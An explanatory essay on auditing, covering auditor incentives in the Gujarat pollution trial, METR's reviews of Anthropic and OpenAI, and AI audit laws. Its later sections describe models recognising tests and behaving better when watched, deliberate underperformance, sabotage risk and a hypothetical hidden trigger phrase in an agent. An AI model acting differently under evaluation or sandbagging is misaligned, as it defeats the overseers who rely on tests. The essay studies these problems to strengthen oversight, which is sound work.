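Suppose three employers use the same résumé screener, and each receives applications from 5,000 men and 5,000 women a year. At each employer, the tool advances 1,250 men (25%) and 900 women (18%), an impact ratio of 0.72. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is more than eight times its standard error, and courts often treat two or three standard errors as significant.

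The first employer commissions an audit, learns of the ratio, and repairs the tool after three months. The second gets the same audit result but does nothing for a year. The third never commissions an audit. For simplicity, assume that the repair closes the gap completely and that neither audit is privileged.

| In the year after the audit | Repaired the tool | Did nothing | Never looked |
|---|---|---|---|
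| Women who miss out because of the gap | About 90 | 350 | 350 |
| Possible disparate-impact claim | Yes, up to the repair | Yes, for the whole year | Yes, for the whole year |
| What the audit proves | The gap, and a prompt response | The gap, and a year of inaction | No audit exists |

All three employers can still argue that the tool is job-related. Suppose the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, and the audit found that without this rule it would choose equally good workers and advance more women. Under federal law, even if the tool is job-related, women can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served it as well. The second employer's audit is written evidence of such an alternative, which the employer then failed to adopt for a year. The women may also try to prove intentional discrimination, which would allow damages for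 distress and, if the employer was recklessly indifferent to their rights, punitive damages. The audit alone would not prove intent, but emails in which managers discussed the result and decided to wait might be enough.

The first employer is in the best position, but women it turned away before the repair can still sue, and they can ask for the audit. US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of fault, but that rule often doesn't protect the report that prompted the repair. The employer also has to choose the repair carefully, because federal law forbids adjusting scores by sex or race. It can stop penalising all applicants for career breaks, but it can't add points to women's scores.

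The third employer has no damaging report, which is why lawyers sometimes advise clients not to audit. But ignorance is no defence to a disparate-impact claim, and an expert can calculate the 0.72 figure from the employer's records. If it kept no usable records, a lawsuit becomes harder to prove, as Mobley's lawyers may be finding with the age claim. Federal guidelines have long allowed agencies to draw an adverse inference from missing records in some cases. However, a 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, so the threat now comes mainly from private lawsuits and the states.

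Considering only liability, an employer that doesn't intend to fix its tool is therefore better off without an audit. Laws that require audits remove that option, at least in principle. In New York City, the third employer would violate Local Law 144, while the second could comply without fixing the tool.

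## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Most of the auditors in the cases so far worked for clients who chose and paid them. That gives an auditor a reason to be lenient, but none of these cases shows how much difference it makes, because nobody ran the same audits under other rules. The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits at factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

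### The ordinary system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases.

The court added safeguards that look strict as written. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. A plant that filed no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

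Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, which suggests that auditors skipped much of the measuring. The board distrusted the reports and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

### The new rules

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary system. The new rules had four parts:

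- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

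Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the ordinary plants, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with a second measurement under both systems.

| Readings within the legal limit (approximate) | Ordinary audits | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the second measurement | 56% | 62% |
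| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to invent readings just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

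Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this difference came from a few very dirty plants, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network they belong to, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

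The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports led to cleaner factories where the owner had reason to fear the regulator, but employers in New York have no such reason to fix a biased hiring tool.

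### Which part of the package worked

The researchers tested the four parts only together, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The trial therefore can't show whether it matters more who chooses the auditor or who pays, or whether the higher fee would have improved the reports by itself.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The improvement in reporting therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme or from firms having more money to spend on audits, since a firm could have spent the extra income at either kind of plant.

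The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But this before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors at ordinary plants also became more accurate when a college had recently checked one of their clients, apparently because they realised they could be checked again.

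### When it pays to shade a report

Suppose an auditor cares only about money. Let *B* be the value of the future business that a lenient report brings in, *p* the chance of detection, and *L* the penalty. The auditor gains by shading the report if

*B* > *p* × *L*

These figures are illustrative. An auditor earns a $5,000 annual profit from a client, who will stay for four more years after a good report but leave after a bad one, so *B* is $20,000. An auditor caught shading a report loses a licence worth $200,000. If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected penalty is only $4,000, so it pays to shade the report. The chance of detection would have to reach 10% for honesty to pay equally well.

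| Arrangement | Gain from shading | Expected penalty | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, 2% detection | $20,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Client chooses, 20% detection | $20,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Random assignment, 2% detection | Any bribe | $4,000 | If the bribe exceeds $4,000 |
| Random assignment, 20% detection | Any bribe | $40,000 | If the bribe exceeds $40,000 |

Duflo and colleagues argue that rechecks aren't enough by themselves, because a reputation for leniency attracts other clients. The second row doesn't count those clients. If there are two, each worth $20,000, the gain from shading rises to $60,000 and shading pays again. Random assignment isn't enough by itself either. When the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples, an auditor can save money by inventing the readings, even if nobody offers a bribe.

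The calculation leaves out auditors who bias their reports without realising it. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A fine doesn't deter an auditor who believes the report is right, but a second measurement can still expose the error.

Gujarat now uses something like the arrangement in the third row. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state, and its software now picks the auditors, so officials have no say in who audits which plant. But by 2019 the board had still not introduced on-site rechecks, and officials read the reports themselves instead, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the trial. The trial measured the 80% fall in false reports with the full package in place, so that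 figure may overstate what the statewide scheme achieves.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's system but kept rules that let plants certify their own compliance. National rules from August 2025 also provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

### Rechecking an AI audit

The colleges could catch a false report because they measured the same pollutants, at the same places, with the same equipment. Some AI audits can be checked this way too. A second team with the same records could recalculate the impact ratio of Larch's loan-scoring program and should get 0.86 again. But it couldn't determine by measurement whether the 12-point gap between creditworthy men and women is acceptable, or whether a frontier model's safeguards are good enough for the model to be released.

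Even tests that produce a number can be hard to repeat. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators of frontier models often use unpublished prompts, that small differences in how they run a test can change the result, and that developers sometimes alter a model during the evaluation. Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. If a second team reaches a different verdict, the first may have been lenient, but it may also have been unlucky or right.

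This weakens deterrence. Suppose a regulator repeats 20% of AI audits, but a repeat audit catches only one in four shaded reports, because experts can usually defend either verdict. A shaded report then has a 5% chance of being caught, so the expected penalty is $10,000, half of what the auditor in the example gains by keeping the client.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the criteria that auditors can already check reliably from those that still lack a sound method. Auditors would have to say when no such method exists. The paper also suggests slipping simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. For instance, a regulator could give an auditor a model with a planted fault. This would test whether the auditor finds and reports a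 known problem, without requiring anyone to agree on how safe a real model is.

Any certified auditor could sample a Gujarat factory's waste water, but evaluators need a frontier developer's cooperation to examine its next model before release. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may put pressure on evaluators to soften criticism. Paying them from a central pool would not remove that pressure unless the developer also had to give them access.

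### Remedies for AI auditors

| Remedy | Effect on the auditor's incentives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pooled fund that assigns auditors | The client can't reward leniency with more work | The fund's managers may have favourites |
| Regulator chooses the auditor, company pays | Much the same, if the company can't dismiss the auditor or withhold the fee | The regulator needs to know which auditors are competent |
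| Disclosure of finances | No direct change, but readers can discount the report | Readers don't know how much to discount it |
| Cooling-off period before an auditor can work for a client | Delays the reward of a good job | Shrinks an already small pool of experts |
| Review of auditors' work | Raises the chance of detection | Reviewers must tell a bad judgement from a reasonable one |

The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose is the closest equivalent to the Gujarat package. A law would make AI companies pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale. An independent administrator would assign auditors according to their skills and conflicts of interest, and pay them for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. A company could object to an auditor who had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement. A protected reserve would pay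 for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original auditor could veto.

Unlike the Gujarat trial, the proposal has no accuracy bonus, which would require a trusted second measurement. It also rules out extra pay for finding more faults, since that could tempt auditors to exaggerate. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, whose field would benefit from guaranteed funding.

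The experiment's way of paying auditors has better precedents than its way of assigning them. Drug makers have paid fees towards the US government's review of their products since 1992, and listed companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of their auditors. But listed companies still hire their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market in which someone other than the audited firm hired the auditor.

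Regulators have since gained some power over who does the audit. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a reviewer at a firm's expense, and the European Commission will choose the notified body for certain AI systems.

A voluntary fund offers less protection. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, but the Board still depends on Meta to add more money to the trust.

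Kalkar and colleagues would also ban auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted a similar separation, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest. Advisory fees add to *B*, the business an auditor loses by upsetting a client. Under such a rule, AIUC could no longer both advise a company and certify its agents.

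Reviewing auditors' work raises *p* instead. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues propose that reviewers examine a random sample of audits, along with those that carry high stakes or attract credible complaints. This is the remedy in the table closest to the rechecks that Gujarat left out.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and business customers, but don't recommend a payment model yet because there is so little evidence about which ones work. This caution is reasonable. The Gujarat trial is a good reason to try assigning auditors, pooling payment and rechecking results together in AI audits, but not to expect an 80% improvement.

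### Cost, expertise and confidentiality

Gujarat's new rules nearly doubled the price of an audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including pollution controls and rechecks, and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. The same calculation for AI would require knowing how much harm better audits would prevent. Audits of frontier models take far more expert time than water sampling, so repeating even a fifth of them would be expensive.

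Finding enough experts may be harder than finding the money. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat trial, and any of them could do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise full-time in evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues say many of these specialists share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. If only two teams can test a model for a particular danger, choosing between them at random makes little difference, and the team that isn't chosen will end up reviewing the work of its only rival.

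New auditors also need time to learn how a complex company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in such cases. Longer assignments save money but give the auditor and client more time to grow close.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick one it trusts with trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses. An assigned auditor may also work for a competitor, and a recheck lets a second team see the same secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount of protection is unsettled, since companies will refuse access without enough of it but can use too much to hide bad findings. They would let auditors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion,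 so that a company couldn't pass an audit by withholding information.

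## METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

The developer of a frontier model usually decides how much an auditor gets to see, no matter who chooses and pays the auditor. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has had more access than most auditors. It takes no fees from the companies it reviews, so it avoids one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. In 2026 it worked inside two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

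In a review published in October, METR found gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's work at Anthropic, published in November, addressed a broader question about the company.

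### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR wanted to know whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models had begun to grow faster, and how much AI itself had contributed to any acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If each model helps build a better one, the better one may help even more, and the company has less time to find dangerous behaviour before the next model arrives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that this process could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

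Only part of METR's work was an audit in the strict sense, which requires criteria fixed beforehand. METR measured the rate of progress, but this was not an audit because nobody had set an acceptable rate. Its review of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August was closer to one, because METR could compare the company's conclusion with the evidence and with a threshold in the company's own policy.

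Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had a team inside Anthropic equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data that outsiders rarely see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

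*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. It worked from Anthropic's records and what the staff told it.

Two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the team has six members, who have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, but it could redact METR's November reports.

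### The estimate

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before then.

| Calculation | Recent rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
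| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of models. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

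Every figure in the table is above 1, so the evidence that progress has accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how much. At 1.1, the change would hardly matter. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence the public can't see, and its team was not unanimous.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the rate has doubled, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

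In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company's progress might speed up by far less than that. Suppose an experiment takes 12 hours to program and 12 hours to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the experiment takes 13 hours instead of 24, so the researcher gets results, some of them useless, only 1.8 times as fast.

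The benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not carry over to more complex work. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important for forecasts, but outsiders cannot easily assess it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

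### Disagreements over Anthropic's risk reports

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. METR also read the private version of the risk report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

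METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of that figure, just as "passed an independent bias audit" was literally true of Larch's program. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

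The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats acceleration past a certain threshold as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this, so METR needed its deep access to reach the finding.

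METR had already criticized the company in May, when it judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration in research before AI could do the research entirely by itself.

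### Who controlled the redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

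Developers' redactions to some earlier METR reports were much less significant. In METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. METR's Sato wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. METR also stated that none of the four companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

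Anthropic also narrowed the inquiry by dropping one check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Losing this check may be a more serious limit than redaction, because METR at least saw the redacted evidence and could tell readers that it mattered, whereas nobody outside Anthropic knows what the dropped check would have found.

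### Reasons for secrecy and proposed answers

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, gave another reason for the November redactions, saying the removed material could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

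A safety advocate who fears rapid progress has good reason to want technical details kept from competitors. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and a reader can't tell which motive was behind any particular redaction in the report.

Security is also a reasonable worry, because every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits (METR, 2026). In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through infrastructure it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

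If evaluators work on the company's machines and premises, as METR's embedded team can, fewer secrets have to leave the company. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI tools could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. For written reports, they propose a redacted version for the public and a full version for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Giving a regulator the full version would have helped in November, since the regulator could have judged whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

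In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, doubts that confidential review is enough. Readers can trust a financial audit without seeing the books because auditors follow settled methods. Cotra argues that there are no such methods yet for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. If she is right, giving a regulator a full confidential report would solve only part of the problem, because other researchers still couldn't find mistakes in METR's reasoning or build on it.

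### METR's money and independence

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access to AI models and free use of them from the companies. For the November assessment, Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units by which developers measure and charge for a model's use), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR has also investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, like some other companies, has given METR access and tokens. If METR used any of those tokens for this investigation, OpenAI helped pay for it, though not for METR's salaries.

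METR protects its independence mainly by disclosing conflicts and keeping control of its methods and conclusions. One member of the METR team reviewing Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also told readers that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

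*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw because of such ties. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

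METR has said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports lacked support and that another understated the problem. This fits poorly with the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it, although METR may have softened its language in places without outsiders being able to tell. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it. Anthropic's own standard for evaluators also includes financial and operational independence from the company, and an evaluator that needs Anthropic's permission for its next review arguably falls short of that.

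### Why a model's answers are not enough

Most outside assessments of frontier AI still use public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test or disclose whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders can test the public model themselves, but some questions require other kinds of access.

| Access | What a reviewer can learn | What may remain hidden |
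|---|---|---|
| Answers from the public product | How this version responds to the reviewer's questions | Unreleased models, and the reasons for an answer |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it noticed a test or planned to mislead | Anything it does not write down |
| The model's internals | Signs of knowledge or intentions that the answers conceal | How the company uses the model |
| Records of training and computing power | What the training rewarded and where resources went | Whatever the company leaves out of the records |
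| Governance records and interviews | Whether staff follow the safety rules and act on warnings | What people choose not to mention |

The Anthropic assessment shows how much access to unreleased models can matter. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. Scores for the unreleased models, which testing the public product could not have supplied, made that explanation much less plausible and raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

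Checking only an agent's answers can also miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Suppose a mistake in the training data makes Larch's late-fee agent waive any sum when a borrower types a certain odd phrase. A tester who never types the phrase will not find the fault, however many ordinary conversations they sample. A reviewer with the training data could search it for examples in which the agent waived too much.

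### Models that recognise a test

AI auditors have a problem that pressure vessel inspectors don't, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. This ability to detect testing is called evaluation awareness.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and measured how well they could tell tests from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which means that, given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

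Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how a model behaves. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that the more aware models were of being tested, the fewer covert actions they took. The researchers varied the models' awareness experimentally, so the result is evidence that awareness caused the change in behaviour.

To see how this affects an audit, let *b* be how often a model misbehaves in real use and *r* the share of tests that it recognises. Assume that it always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise acts as it would in real use. The auditor then observes

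observed rate = *b* × (1 − *r*)

If the model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests (*r* = 0.8) and behaves well in those, the auditor observes misbehaviour in 5% × 0.2, or 1%, of tests. Running more tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%, so the problem differs from that of driverless cars, where tests are limited by too few trials. An auditor who knew *r* could recover the true rate by dividing the observed rate by (1 − *r*). As *r* approaches 1, the auditor learns almost nothing from a clean result.

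Estimating *r* requires more than the model's answers. A reviewer who can read the model's reasoning can count how often it mentions a test, but this gives only a minimum, since the model may recognise a test without writing that down. Researchers with access to the model's internals can try to suppress its recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also compare tests with records of real use, if the company keeps and shares them.

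METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed little risk of sabotage. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but worried that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, might have weakened Anthropic's tests and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected. Cotra has a related doubt about benchmarks for good behaviour, because training may simply have taught models to do well on them.

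METR's estimate of acceleration is less exposed to this problem, because it depends on how many hard tasks the models can solve. Recognising a test doesn't help a model solve a task that is beyond it. A model could deliberately do badly, though, in which case METR would have underestimated the newer models.

### Auditing the whole company

A dangerous model can cause harm before any customer uses it, for instance if thieves copy it or it acts against its developer's wishes during internal research. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. They list four kinds of risk to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

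METR moved in this direction with its pilot of February and March 2026, which examined the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The pilot was broader than a product test, but it still covered mainly one of the four kinds of risk, so a favourable METR report would not show whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager.

Audits can therefore differ a good deal in breadth and depth, and readers need a way to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. (Three of their many co-authors work at METR.)

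| Level | Access and scope | Reliance on the company's word | Confidence it supports | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, mainly about a particular system | Heavy | Limited conclusions about that system | Yes; the peak of practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less | Firmer conclusions, including about the company | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
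| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Auditors take few assumptions for granted | High | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to expose a company that tries to deceive | Least | Auditors can rule out deception that would change the conclusion | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 need further research on technical tools and on how companies and auditors could organise the work.

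The Anthropic assessment probably belongs between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR saw much non-public data, interviewed staff and studied the company's progress across several models, all of which goes beyond AAL-1. But the assessment covered only one of the company's risks, and METR depended on records that Anthropic selected or could withhold. The dropped check on computing power would have brought the assessment closer to AAL-2.

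METR's work at OpenAI fits AAL-1 in scope, since it concerned a single system. It went deeper than AAL-1 because the reviewers tested the system themselves and did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of how well it worked. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from February 2026 are also AAL-1. METR had access to non-public material, but it mostly judged whether Anthropic's own argument was coherent.

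None of these reviews comes near AAL-4. METR said that the methods it used in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified its records in 2026, and a company trying to deceive METR is unlikely to have let it publish that the company's public report understated the acceleration. Still, METR relied on material from the company it was reviewing, as PIP's auditors did. To catch a similar fraud at an AI company, an auditor would have to account for the company's computing hardware independently, so that nobody could train or run a model in secret. Companies can refuse such audits unless the law requires them.

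## The Illinois and California audit laws of 2026

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that set rules for AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Later that month, six technology companies promised the White House they would bring in auditors voluntarily. None of these arrangements requires an auditor to decide whether a model is safe.

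### Whom the Illinois act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The audit requirement applies only to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue doesn't need an audit, though it must still report serious incidents. Larch trains no frontier model, so the act doesn't apply to it.

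The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from bad medical advice given to thousands of people one at a time.

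From January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which documents its procedures for managing these risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part.

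The developer decides what its framework contains under each of these headings. The act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no standard for how well a safeguard must work.

### The yearly audit

No state body approves the auditors. The developer chooses one with "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year, which gives auditors an incentive to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment removed that incentive by assigning auditors at random.

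The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. METR had no such right at Anthropic, which could decline individual requests. Under the act, a developer may make the auditor read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act mentions only "materials", so a developer might argue that the right does not cover interviewing staff or testing an unreleased model.

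The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, the part of the act on frameworks and disclosure
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for ensuring compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority
- the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
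- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
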